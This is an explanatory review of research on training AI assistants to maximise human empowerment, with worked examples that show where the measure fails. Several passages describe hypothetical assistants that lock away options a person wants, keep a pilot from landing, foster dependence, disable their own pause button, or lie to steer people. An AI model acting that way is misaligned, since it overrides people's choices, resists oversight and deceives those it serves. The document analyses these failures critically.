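Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained assistants to keep as many future states as possible open to another agent, the "leader". The assistants did not know the leader's goal. The paper measures the leader's choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader could be in after n steps.
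- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also reflects how likely each state is.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice is the first term in the formula for mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), so it equals effective empowerment only when nothing is random. A lamp that flickers at random has an entropy of 1 bit even if its switch is disconnected, so entropic choice would overstate the person's control. Immediate choice, like effective empowerment, rewards variety for its own sake, so a leader that walks straight to the only apple it wants scores near zero even if its path is clear.

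Even so, immediate choice tended to be high when the leader did well. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader earned a normalised reward of 94.3%, and its immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, these figures fell to 4.0% and 19.1%. An assistant trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

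In a game of tag, three assistants trained this way protected the leader from its pursuers better than assistants that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the shared reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader. They also tried a task without movement, in which an assistant hands out three types of resource to two consumers that each want only two of them. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the assistant handed out resources at random, 8% when its training reward reflected their preferences, and 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice.

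Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy in the foraging game and tag. Those results therefore do not show that an assistant could have learned to estimate immediate choice by observation, which was the purpose of the method. Their grid experiments do show this on a small scale, because there the assistant built its own record of which states usually follow which.

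The grid experiments also included AvE. In one, the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. In the other, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the assistant only had to stay out of the way. AvE was tested with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door at 2 to 5 steps and kept the corridor clear at 1 and 2. Only a two-step horizon worked for both, and the original ten-step setting worked for neither.

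The choice-based assistant succeeded at both tasks when it used a long horizon and gave enough weight to the future. With the same weight but a short horizon, it blocked the corridor entrance and kept the leader from the apple. The corridor is a dead end with few places to go, so the assistant treated entering it as a loss of choice.

### Comparing futures with and without the person's action

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues remove the contribution of noise from their estimate of effective empowerment by measuring how much a person's action changes the odds of each later state. Calculating these odds directly is impractical when each state is an image, so they train neural networks to recognise which later state followed which moment.

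Three networks each turn their input into a list of numbers, known as a representation.

| Representation | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| φ | The current state, the assistant's action and the person's action |
| φ′ | The current state and the assistant's action |
| ψ | A later state from the same stretch of play |

The training works as follows.

1. Take N moments from recorded play. For each one, also take a state that followed it, a random number of steps later.
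2. Calculate a representation x for each moment with φ, and a representation y for each later state with ψ.
3. Score every pairing of a moment with a later state, including the wrong pairings. The score is the inner product x · y, which multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.
4. Adjust the networks to increase

Σᵢ [ log ( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ) ) + log ( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · yᵢ) ) ].

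5. Do the same with φ′ in place of φ.

The formula in step 4 is the contrastive loss. Its first fraction is the probability the scores assign to the right later state for moment i, and its second is the probability they assign to the right moment for later state i. If there are only two candidates, and the right one scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the fraction is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Training pushes it towards 1.

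Networks that do this well end up encoding how much likelier a later state g is after a particular moment than in general:

φ · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a_R, a_H) / p(g) ] + constant,

φ′ · ψ(g) = log [ p(g | s, a_R) / p(g) ] + constant.

Here s is the current state, a_R is the assistant's action and a_H is the person's. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels p(g) and leaves

log [ p(g | s, a_R, a_H) / p(g | s, a_R) ] + constant,

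which is how much the person's action changed the odds of g.

For example, suppose a person is in the kitchen in 10% of all recorded states. From where they stand now, they have a 40% chance of being there later, or 80% if they step left. If we ignore the constants and use base-2 logarithms, the first inner product is log₂(0.8 / 0.1) = 3 and the second is log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2, a difference of 1 bit. If the assistant has blocked the hallway so that stepping left doesn't change the person's chance of being in the kitchen later, the difference is zero.

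This difference is the assistant's reward. Its average over the person's actions and the states that follow equals the effective empowerment of the person's next action, plus a constant that does not affect which policy is best, at least if every episode has the same length. The assistant uses reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, and it keeps updating the three networks as it gathers experience. It needs no list of goals and no simulator, but it must observe the person's actions. Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward under certain assumptions.

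#### More blocks and a shared kitchen

Their first tests used Du and colleagues' grid, in which an assistant moves blocks that stand between a simulated person and a goal. With the original two blocks, the contrastive method and AvE earned similar rewards in the end, but AvE learned faster. Myers and colleagues then tried 5, 7 and 10 blocks. On the harder grids, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random, while the contrastive assistant did much better than AvE. A version that considered only the person's immediate empowerment did far worse than the full method. Looking ahead may have helped because clearing a path can take several moves before the person gains anything.

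The second set of tests used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and work together to prepare and serve dishes. A program trained to imitate recorded behaviour played the human cook. The table gives the average reward (higher is better) in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Random assistant | Reward inference | AvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 69.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 |
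| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The contrastive method scored highest in every kitchen. In Cramped Room, its score was about a third higher than the random assistant's, while almost nothing got done with AvE. In Coordination Ring, all four scores were low, and the result comes from only five training runs.

In one Coordination Ring episode, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. An assistant trained to get soup served quickly might have filled the nearly full pot first. Myers and colleagues explain that their assistant follows the cook's lead because this increases the effect of the cook's actions.

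These results support the claim that the contrastive method improves on AvE much more strongly than the claim that empowerment works better than guessing goals. The reward-inference assistant, which tries to recover the person's reward from their behaviour, did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and barely better in the third. Any competent assistant should beat random actions, so this one was probably a weak example of goal inference. On the grid, goal inference and reward inference failed on everything except the easiest version, even though the goal-inferring assistant had a model of the world to plan with. That assistant came from Du and colleagues' paper, and it sometimes put a block on the goal and left it there.

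Every "human" in these experiments was a program, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. Their assistant also learns by trial and error, so a person helping to train it from scratch would have to put up with many useless or obstructive actions. Simulated people avoid this problem, but researchers then have to check how closely they resemble real ones. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) used people recruited online to play the user in a shopping task to validate its simulated user. It used others in the role of the assistant to compare human helpers with models.

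### Robots among pedestrians

A robot crossing a crowd can leave people more or less freedom to choose where they walk, even if it isn't helping anyone reach a goal. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a robot earns reward for pedestrians' empowerment, which it calculates from a map of the space around each person. The evaluation took place in simulation.

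*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate robots rather than train them. The robot and a group of simulated pedestrians start on a circle and head for the opposite side, so they all meet near the middle. Each pedestrian's state is a map of which nearby cells are occupied and how fast the occupants are moving. The paper defines empowerment as a maximum over behaviour, but the network that represents the pedestrian's behaviour learns to imitate recorded actions, so the estimate is closer to effective empowerment.

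The pedestrians' empowerment fell as the simulated crowd converged, then recovered once they had passed one another. It was also lower in larger crowds. A standard discomfort score stayed at zero for most of an episode and jumped only during a close encounter, so the drop in empowerment was an earlier sign that space was running out.

Baddam and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods and found differences in average empowerment that were unlikely to be due to chance, although two of the methods did not differ significantly from each other. A significant difference does not show which robot people would prefer to share a pavement with. Success rates also varied widely. One method reached its goal in 99% of trials, and another, which drove in a straight line, did so in 5%. Baddam and colleagues included failed trials in the empowerment scores, and a collision ended a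 trial early, so, as they acknowledge, a method that often fails can still have a high score. The average also leaves out how a collision affects a pedestrian's freedom of movement afterwards. They did not ask real pedestrians how free they felt, and they recommend user studies to find out whether the measure matches people's perceptions.

### Writing the predictable part and stopping

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that suggest computer code while a person types. The assistants are large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Such an assistant may offer a long block of code that starts well but later makes a wrong assumption about what the programmer wants. If the programmer accepts it, they then have to find and fix the mistake. Their method, Empower, trains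 the assistant to write the predictable text and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

#### The entropy bound

Let c be the text so far, X the next token the person would write, and F the text at some later point. The effective empowerment of writing that token is

I(X; F | c) = H(X | c) − H(X | F, c) ≤ H(X | c).

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. If everyone would write the same token next, H(X | c) is zero, so the person loses no influence by leaving that token to the assistant.

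Calculating H(X | c) exactly would require the probability of everything this person might write. Ellis and colleagues instead take a finished text and estimate H(X | c) as −log₂ of the probability that a language model assigns to the token its author wrote. A token with a probability of 99% contributes 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 8 contributes 3 bits. Estimating an average from a single token is crude, but easy to do.

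To create a training example, they pick a random point in a finished program and find the longest continuation whose total is below a threshold η:

−log₂ p(next i tokens | c) < η.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first four have a combined probability of 0.83, or 0.27 bits. With the fifth, the combined probability is 0.41, or 1.27 bits. With a limit of η = 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the person. The bits add up, so even very predictable text eventually reaches the limit. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the assistant stops after 22.

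This procedure needs no ratings from people, but the bound is less informative than it looks. As long as the later text F still contains the token X, anyone who reads F knows what X was, so H(X | F, c) is zero and effective empowerment equals the entropy. Every token that is hard to predict therefore counts as influential, including an arbitrary variable name that has no effect on what the program does. Empower also never calculates how much control the person has after the assistant stops. It assumes that getting through the predictable text brings them sooner to a choice that matters.

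#### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. A language model wrote the solutions, and nobody removed the wrong ones, although the researchers describe the training data as text written by a human. They then tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. At each turn the assistant suggested a continuation, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, then wrote at most ten more tokens.

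The alternatives included the same assistants without training, some with a limit of ten tokens per suggestion and some without, and assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.6% | 7.0% |
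| Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen3 (8B) | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen3 (14B) | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen3 (8B) | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen3 (14B) | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six combinations, although its lead in the fifth is about the size of the standard error. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. In their full results, Empower improves on the version trained to write 20 tokens by about that much in only one combination, where the success rate rises from 9.7% to 28.2%. In the other five, the improvement ranges from 31% to 151%.

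They also used a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. Each correct program loses a little of its value for every token the programmer has to read, and five times as much for every token they have to write. Empower came first on this score too. With the Llama programmer, the untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had a higher acceptance rate than Empower but led to fewer correct programs.

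The set-up favours a cautious assistant because the simulated programmer, unlike a real one, cannot change or delete code that is already in the program, so accepting a bad suggestion does permanent damage. The results show that stopping at the right place is better than the other ways of making suggestions, but they include no score for the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell whether the assistant helped.

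They also don't test empowerment against goal inference, because none of the alternatives keeps track of what the programmer might be trying to do. Empower itself involves some guessing, since the assistants are prompted to infer what code the person wants next. Its training adds a rule for when to stop.

### Eighteen people

In the user study, each participant wrote Python to simulate either a player walking across a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual keys. They worked for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers could see which assistant was which. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 (8B), one with Empower training and the other without it and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair after a pilot study.

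| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower corresponds to 14 of the 18 participants choosing it. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the chance that at least 14 would choose it if each participant decided by tossing a coin. Also counting results equally lopsided against Empower doubles this to 0.031, which is still statistically significant. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

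Participants accepted a larger share of suggestions from Empower than from the untrained assistant, a statistically significant difference. However, the untrained assistant made so many more suggestions that each participant accepted slightly more of them in total, about 21 compared with 17. Participants deleted less of what they accepted from Empower, but the untrained assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long, so there was more to delete. A comparison with an assistant whose suggestions were as short as Empower's but cut off at arbitrary points would have shown whether people liked where Empower's suggestions stopped or just that they were short.

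The user study also used a different threshold from the simulations. In the simulations, η was 0.32, so the training text ended when its total probability fell to about 80%. Ellis and colleagues used η = 4 for the user study, which lets the text continue until its probability falls to about 6%. The assistant therefore no longer writes only what almost anyone would write, and the people tested a rather different version of the method from the simulated programmers. All of the problems were short, contest-style exercises, and Ellis and colleagues note that real-world code often differs in style and difficulty.

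They do not report whether participants solved more problems or finished sooner with Empower. The study is evidence that people found this assistant less intrusive, a useful result for a method trained without human feedback, but it does not measure whether they had more control over their programs. The training rule would also make sense to an engineer who had never heard of empowerment and just wanted the assistant to stop when unsure.

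Another way to test the stopping points would be to compare them with the judgement of human helpers. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes a study design that could be used for this. Participants see a brain teaser and its solution, follow a student's reasoning step by step, and can pause at any point to write the student a message. The study therefore records both when people step in and what they say.

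Asking people which assistant they like is probably a poor substitute for such a test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real-world use of AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

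## When does the measure mistake help for control, or control for help?

Approval ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant leaves people in control, and empowerment, measured in bits, can mislead too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare capacity with several related quantities and warn that none of them is "the amount of control the human exerted". Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the person wanted the result. A few invented cases with rooms and buttons show the mistakes this can cause.

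### Carried to the right room

A person has four buttons, each of which takes them to a different room, so they have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. An assistant that knows they want the kitchen then starts taking them there whichever button they press. Their empowerment falls to 0 bits because every button now has the same result, but they are certain to reach the kitchen. If their hand slips and presses the wrong button three times in ten, they would have reached it only 70% of the time without the assistant.

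Effective empowerment is no better as a guide to success. Without the assistant, someone who always wants the kitchen has some effective empowerment only because their hand sometimes slips. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out more generally that a person who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates none of the information that effective empowerment measures.

The zero is easier to defend if the person might change their mind. Suppose the assistant learned about the kitchen from last week's diary and never checks again. On a day when the person wants the library, all four buttons still lead to the kitchen, so 0 bits correctly measures their control over where they go. If they want to go somewhere other than the kitchen one day in ten, they succeed 90% of the time and can do nothing about the other 10%.

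The zero is misleading if the person told the assistant where to go. Speaking is also an action, and if the calculation includes the four room names they could say, capacity is 2 bits again, even though the buttons do nothing. The case is harder if the assistant reads the wish from a brain scan. The person would always end up in the room they wanted, but capacity would still be 0 bits because the channel starts from actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information outcomes reveal about a person's goal cannot exceed the person's empowerment, but they assume that the robot can learn about the goal only through what the person does. A brain scanner breaks that assumption, so with four equally likely wishes, outcomes would reveal 2 bits about the goal while empowerment stayed at zero.

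The same distinction applies to the blocked hallway from Du and colleagues. They acknowledged that, depending on the context, carrying the person could help more than clearing a path. Suppose the hallway leads to four rooms and the person cannot get past the objects in it.

| What the robot does | Where the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Where they started | 0 bits |
| Clears the path | Where they started, or any of the four rooms | 2.32 bits |
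| Carries them without asking, measured when it puts them down | The far end | 0 bits |
| Carries them without asking, measured after they have walked on | Any of the four rooms | 2 bits |

Over the longer horizon, carrying scores only 0.32 bits less than clearing, because a person who is carried loses the option of staying behind. For someone who cannot walk, clearing the path adds nothing, while a robot that carries them only when asked gives them 1 bit, since they can go or stay. A low score therefore indicates a real loss when the person could not have refused. It is a false alarm when they agreed through an action the calculation leaves out, or when the horizon ends just before they are free to act again.

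Yang and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage. Some measures of side effects are based only on which states remain reachable. If an assistant takes over deciding when someone goes to a room, the room is still reachable, so these measures don't change, but the person's empowerment falls.

### Rooms that depend on a helper

Someone who can walk to only two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment. With an obedient assistant that takes them to any of eight rooms they name, they have 3 bits. The extra 2 bits appear because the assistant's policy is part of the person's channel. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the probability of the next state s′ after the person's action a_h is

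p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π(a_r | s) p(s′ | s, a_h, a_r),

where the sum runs over the assistant's possible actions a_r, and π is its policy. The assistant obeys by reacting at the next step, once the person's request has become part of the state s. A lift with eight buttons would give the same 3 bits. The formula makes no distinction between a machine that someone operates and a helper that chooses to cooperate.

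This is often the right way to count. A wheelchair user has more control with the chair than without it, even though the chair could break. Salge and Polani want robots to respond predictably because a person who can rely on the response can do more. The score can also reflect a helper's unreliability. If the assistant turns up nine days in ten and the person can see whether it is there, their average empowerment is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 bits.

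But the average would be the same if the assistant worked perfectly for nine years and then disappeared for the tenth. The score also doesn't distinguish this person from one who can walk to all eight rooms, since both have 3 bits while the assistant is there. If the assistant's owner withdraws it, the person who can walk to all eight rooms still has 3 bits, while the other has 1.

An assistant that maximises the person's score has no reason to protect what they can do without it. Suppose its equipment blocks the staircase to the two rooms the person used to reach alone, and it takes them to those rooms when asked. Their score is still 3 bits, but it would fall to zero if the assistant left.

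Relying on an assistant can also weaken a person's control over it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a robot that tries to increase human power. The paper calculates this power from *capability*, which is the probability, discounted for delay, that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. In a simple model, the robot usually lets the person pause it, but it disables the pause button if the person has much more power with the robot than without it.

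### Choices that close off other choices

A person can have many options without getting to use the one they want. Suppose someone in a hall can go to any of eight places at each step, which gives them 3 bits of empowerment. Seven of the places leave them with the same choice at the next step. They want to go to the eighth, which is behind a door that locks after them. From then on they could only move between two rooms, which would give them 1 bit.

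An assistant could lock the door first, leaving seven places, or 2.81 bits at every step. Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of the person's empowerment over time, with each step counting 10% less than the one before. The sum is 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 if the person leaves at once and 28.1 if the door stays locked, so the assistant does best by removing the one option the person would have used.

An agent that maximises its own empowerment behaves similarly. In an example from Salge and Polani, it might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it would not jump, because climbing back up would be slow and difficult. This caution does no harm if the agent has no other goals. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment imposes the same caution on someone who may have good reasons to give up some options.

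Vivek Myers and colleagues consider this conflict perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, they give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The child leaves them with far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having the child.

Suppose the family could travel to 16 places without a child and to 4 with one. Having a child then lowers their empowerment over the next holiday from 4 bits to 2. This result depends on what the state includes. If the state also described the rest of family life, the measure would include the many new futures a child makes possible, and empowerment might rise.

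Even if we count only holidays, a longer horizon seems to solve the problem. Before the decision, the family has 16 possible futures without a child and 4 with one. All 20 are distinguishable, so the family's empowerment is 4.32 bits. An assistant that prevented them from having a child would lower it to 4 bits.

This answer works if the assistant scores only the moment before the decision, but most assistants, including the one that Myers and colleagues trained, add up scores over time. Once the child is born, the family has 2 bits at each holiday, compared with 4 if the assistant had intervened. After enough holidays, this difference outweighs the 0.32 bits that the assistant loses at the start by intervening. Effective empowerment gives the decision even less weight, because the option of not having a child adds nothing if the family is certain to have one.

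Empowerment would fall by the same amount if someone went through the locking door by mistake, and in that case an assistant that stopped them would be helping. To tell a mistake from a decision, the assistant needs to know something about what the person wants, and one way to find out is to ask.

Heitzig and Potham show that a robot based on capability can have a reason to ask. In their example, a person orders one of two actions that end the interaction, and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The robot can require the person to give the same order several times in a row, and it starts again if the answers differ. Their formula gives the person's capability for each version:

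| Orders required in a row | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. A third order would catch a few more mistakes, but the extra delay and chances for error outweigh this benefit. Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because the calculation of capacity does not include human mistakes.

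They expect that the robot will always obey eventually, because a person who can never carry out a choice can't reach that goal. But their formal result assumes a robot that gives no weight to the person's power at later steps, so it doesn't show what would happen in a case like the family's, where the robot weighs the choice against years of having fewer options.

### Who is flying the lander?

Du and colleagues' hovering copilot for *Lunar Lander* partly resembles an assistant that locks a door, since landing is an irreversible choice. But the copilot's empowerment bonus also did not depend on who was steering.

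Du and colleagues call the shared system's empowerment coupled because the pilot and copilot control the same craft. A simple craft with four possible moves, each leading to a different position, can show what this description hides. Its copilot receives the pilot's input and decides what to send to the engines.

| What the copilot does | Bits from random commands sent to the engines | Pilot's capacity |
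|---|---|---|
| Passes on every input | 2 | 2 |
| Passes on a random half and replaces the rest with random moves | 2 | 0.45 |
| Replaces every input with a random move | 2 | 0 |

Simulations that send random commands to the engines give 2 bits in every row because they test the craft but not how the copilot treats the pilot. Du and colleagues' variance bonus has the same limitation.

It might seem possible to calculate the joint information and then divide it between the pilot and the copilot. Let H be the pilot's input, C the command that the copilot sends, and S the craft's final position. The rules of information theory allow the split

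I(H, C; S) = I(H; S) + I(C; S | H).

If the copilot passes on every input, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero, so the pilot seems to have all the control. But an equally valid split is

I(H, C; S) = I(C; S) + I(H; S | C),

and this time the copilot gets 2 bits and the pilot none, because the pilot's input adds nothing once we know which command reached the engines. The information alone doesn't determine who deserves the credit.

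Some joint control may not belong to either agent. If two people flip the switches of a staircase lamp at random, out of each other's sight, we learn nothing about the lamp from the position of one switch, but from both positions we can work out whether it is lit, which is 1 bit of information.

The pilot's capacity avoids this ambiguity because we measure it by keeping the copilot's policy fixed, varying only the pilot's inputs, and sending each input through the copilot. The bits measured with random commands to the craft could still be a useful shortcut if something else ensured that the copilot respected the pilot. Du and colleagues' copilot had such a safeguard in its threshold for replacing the pilot's actions.

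However, the copilot's estimates of each action's value included the bonus, so a higher weight on the bonus should make more of the pilot's attempts to land fall short of the threshold. This probably explains why the copilot overrode pilots when the weight was high, though Du and colleagues did not test it. The safeguard would have been more independent if the copilot had left the bonus out of these estimates.

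### Teaching, guiding and manipulating

Transfer empowerment from an assistant to a person does not record how the assistant exerts its influence. Consider three assistants that can each send one of four messages, after which the person goes to one of four rooms:

- A teacher chooses which of four locks to explain, and the person practises by opening that door.
- A guide truthfully says which room contains the person's lost keys.
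- A manipulator lies about where the keys are, to get the person into whichever room it prefers.

If the person always responds as expected, each assistant has 2 bits of transfer empowerment. The formula uses only the probability of each room after each message, so the result does not depend on whether the message is true or whether the person would object if they knew why the assistant sent it.

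Guckelsberger and colleagues could reply that they never used transfer by itself and that they gave the player's own empowerment a larger weight. This offers some protection, because an assistant that locked the player in a room would lose more from the drop in the player's empowerment than it gained from the rise in transfer.

Empowerment offers less protection against lies. Someone who has been told the wrong room for the keys can still walk into any of the four rooms, so they have 2 bits of empowerment, the same as someone who was told the truth. If the assistant falsely says that three of the doors are locked, the person's objective empowerment is still 2 bits, but their subjective empowerment, which is calculated from what they believe, falls to zero. Scoring subjective empowerment would penalise this lie, but it would reward an assistant for telling people that locked doors are open.

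Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to influence people in both good and bad ways, although it maximises human power and has no transfer term. Their intuition is that it would give people useful information and teach them skills. But they also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave everyone with less power.

Suppose two people could open a heavy gate together, but neither will push because each expects the other not to. Each can reach only one place, so each has 0 bits of empowerment. If a robot falsely tells each of them that the other has already agreed to push, both push and the gate opens. Each can then reach four places, so the lie has raised each person's empowerment to 2 bits.

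Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, since the robot would use it only when it increases people's power overall. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its model of how they behave. This would discourage some lies, but perhaps not the one about the gate, which becomes true as soon as both people believe it.

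### Testing the repairs

The table applies five possible repairs to these cases. Yang and colleagues proposed measuring harm to bystanders by comparison with a reference policy, and Salge and Polani proposed reversing the direction of transfer. The verdicts follow from the examples above.

| Repair | Carried to the right room | Reliance on a helper | Blocking a choice the person wants | Lies that steer a person |
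|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a reference policy | Shows whether the assistant caused the loss | Shows what the assistant adds | No help | No help |
| Score the person with the assistant absent | Removes false alarms, but also real ones | Shows what remains if help ends | No help | Can reveal teaching, but not lies |
| Use a longer horizon | Works if the person is free to act afterwards | Works only if the model includes withdrawal | Works for a single score before the choice | No help |
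| Measure transfer from person to assistant | No help | Can reward more reliance | No help | Removes the direct reward for steering |
| Vary only the person's actions | No help | No help | Separates pilot from copilot, but may still favour hovering | No help |

#### Comparing with a reference policy

Yang and colleagues subtract a bystander's total effective empowerment under the trained assistant from the total under a reference assistant. The same subtraction can be done with capacity, for the person the assistant is meant to help. At the panel with four buttons, the person has 2 bits if the assistant does nothing and 0 if it always takes them to the kitchen, so the assistant has taken away 2 bits. If the panel was already broken, the difference is zero, which is correct because the assistant didn't cause the loss.

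The result depends on which assistant is the reference. Yang and colleagues mention one that gives no help and one that acts at random. A random assistant might take the person to any room regardless of the button, which also leaves them with 0 bits. Compared with the random assistant, the kitchen assistant does no harm.

#### Removing the assistant

The result also depends on when the comparison starts. In the staircase example, the person has 3 bits with the trained assistant and would have 1 if it had done nothing from the beginning, so it appears to have added 2. If we instead remove the assistant today and leave its equipment on the stairs, the person drops to 0 bits, a loss of 3. The 1-bit difference shows that the assistant has damaged the person's own abilities.

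Scoring people without the assistant can also sometimes distinguish teaching from other kinds of influence. Someone who could reach two rooms alone and has learned to open the doors to six more goes from 1 bit to 3, while someone who was only guided or lied to may stay at 1. But an assistant credited only for this score would have no reason to carry anything, steady a spacecraft or do any other work that stops when it leaves.

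Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise. The robot would keep counting its help, but assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or even try to minimise people's power. This should give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. For example, it might assume a 5% chance of turning against the person, who would then have only the staircase.

| | Staircase blocked | Staircase clear | Gain from clearing it |
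|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of failure | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 0 |
| 5% chance, ordinary average | 2.85 bits | 2.90 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 5% chance, risk-averse average | 2.57 bits | 2.80 bits | 0.23 bits |

The last row uses the kind of average that Heitzig and Potham prefer, applied to a single moment, with its three settings for aversion to inequality and risk all at 1. This average gives more weight to outcomes in which someone has almost no power. It makes keeping the staircase clear more than four times as valuable as it is under an ordinary average, but the robot would still block the staircase if that brought a larger benefit elsewhere. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the idea in a working system.

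#### Changing the horizon or the direction of transfer

A longer horizon can distinguish a person whom the robot carries once from a person whom it never lets choose. Once the robot puts someone down at the end of the hallway, their empowerment recovers to 2 bits. If the robot keeps overriding them, their empowerment is 0 bits at any horizon. A longer horizon doesn't show that help will later be withdrawn unless the model includes the withdrawal, and a horizon that is too long makes most situations look equally good.

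Reversing transfer so that it runs from person to assistant stops the formula from directly rewarding an assistant for steering people, but the assistant could still lie for another reason, such as to open the gate. The reversed measure may also encourage reliance, because an assistant that responds to every request scores well even if the person is forgetting how to manage alone.

#### Counting only the person's actions

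Varying only the pilot's inputs ranks the three copilots correctly, at 2, 0.45 and 0 bits. It doesn't help with the kitchen or the eight rooms, because those calculations already vary only the person's actions.

A copilot with this reward may also keep the pilot from landing. Suppose one of the craft's four moves is to land, which ends the game. A copilot that obeys every input gives the pilot 2 bits, but collects nothing more if the pilot lands immediately. A copilot that obeys every input except the order to land gives the pilot log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits at every step. If each later step again counts 10% less than the one before, this copilot collects 15.8 bits instead of 2, all from control that the pilot really has. Landing would be the better choice only if the copilot's reward included something about what the pilot wants.

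## Does more empowerment help people get what they want?

Empowerment ignores goals, so an assistant that raises a person's empowerment might not help them get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the first encouraging result, a theorem in which higher effective empowerment raises the minimum average reward that people are guaranteed to earn. Myers and colleagues knew of no earlier formal link between empowerment and reward.

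### A guaranteed minimum

The theorem is about a person who could have any of a wide range of goals. Each goal is a reward function, which gives a value to every state of the world. Whatever the goal, the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking that action. They act at random when β is zero and almost always take the best action when β is very large.

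For a long enough horizon, the theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time. J is their reward on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. The formula uses natural logarithms, so E is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a person has β = 5 and an effective empowerment of 1 nat, their average reward must be at least e/5, or about 2.72/5 = 0.54.

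The argument starts from the premise that the effects of any single action die out over a long enough horizon. The action still carries information about the distant future because it is a clue to the person's goal, which affects where they will go later. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information that people's actions give about their goals. Actions give much of this information only if some options are better for the person than others, and someone who can pick the better options earns more reward.

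A guaranteed minimum is useful, but a higher one doesn't necessarily mean people earn more. One assistant might guarantee an average reward of 0.54 while people actually earn 0.9, and a more empowering one might guarantee 0.77 while they earn 0.8. The guarantee also shrinks as people become more rational. With β = 50, an effective empowerment of 1 nat guarantees only 0.05. A very rational person reveals a preference even between two options that are almost equally good, so their actions can be informative when little is at stake.

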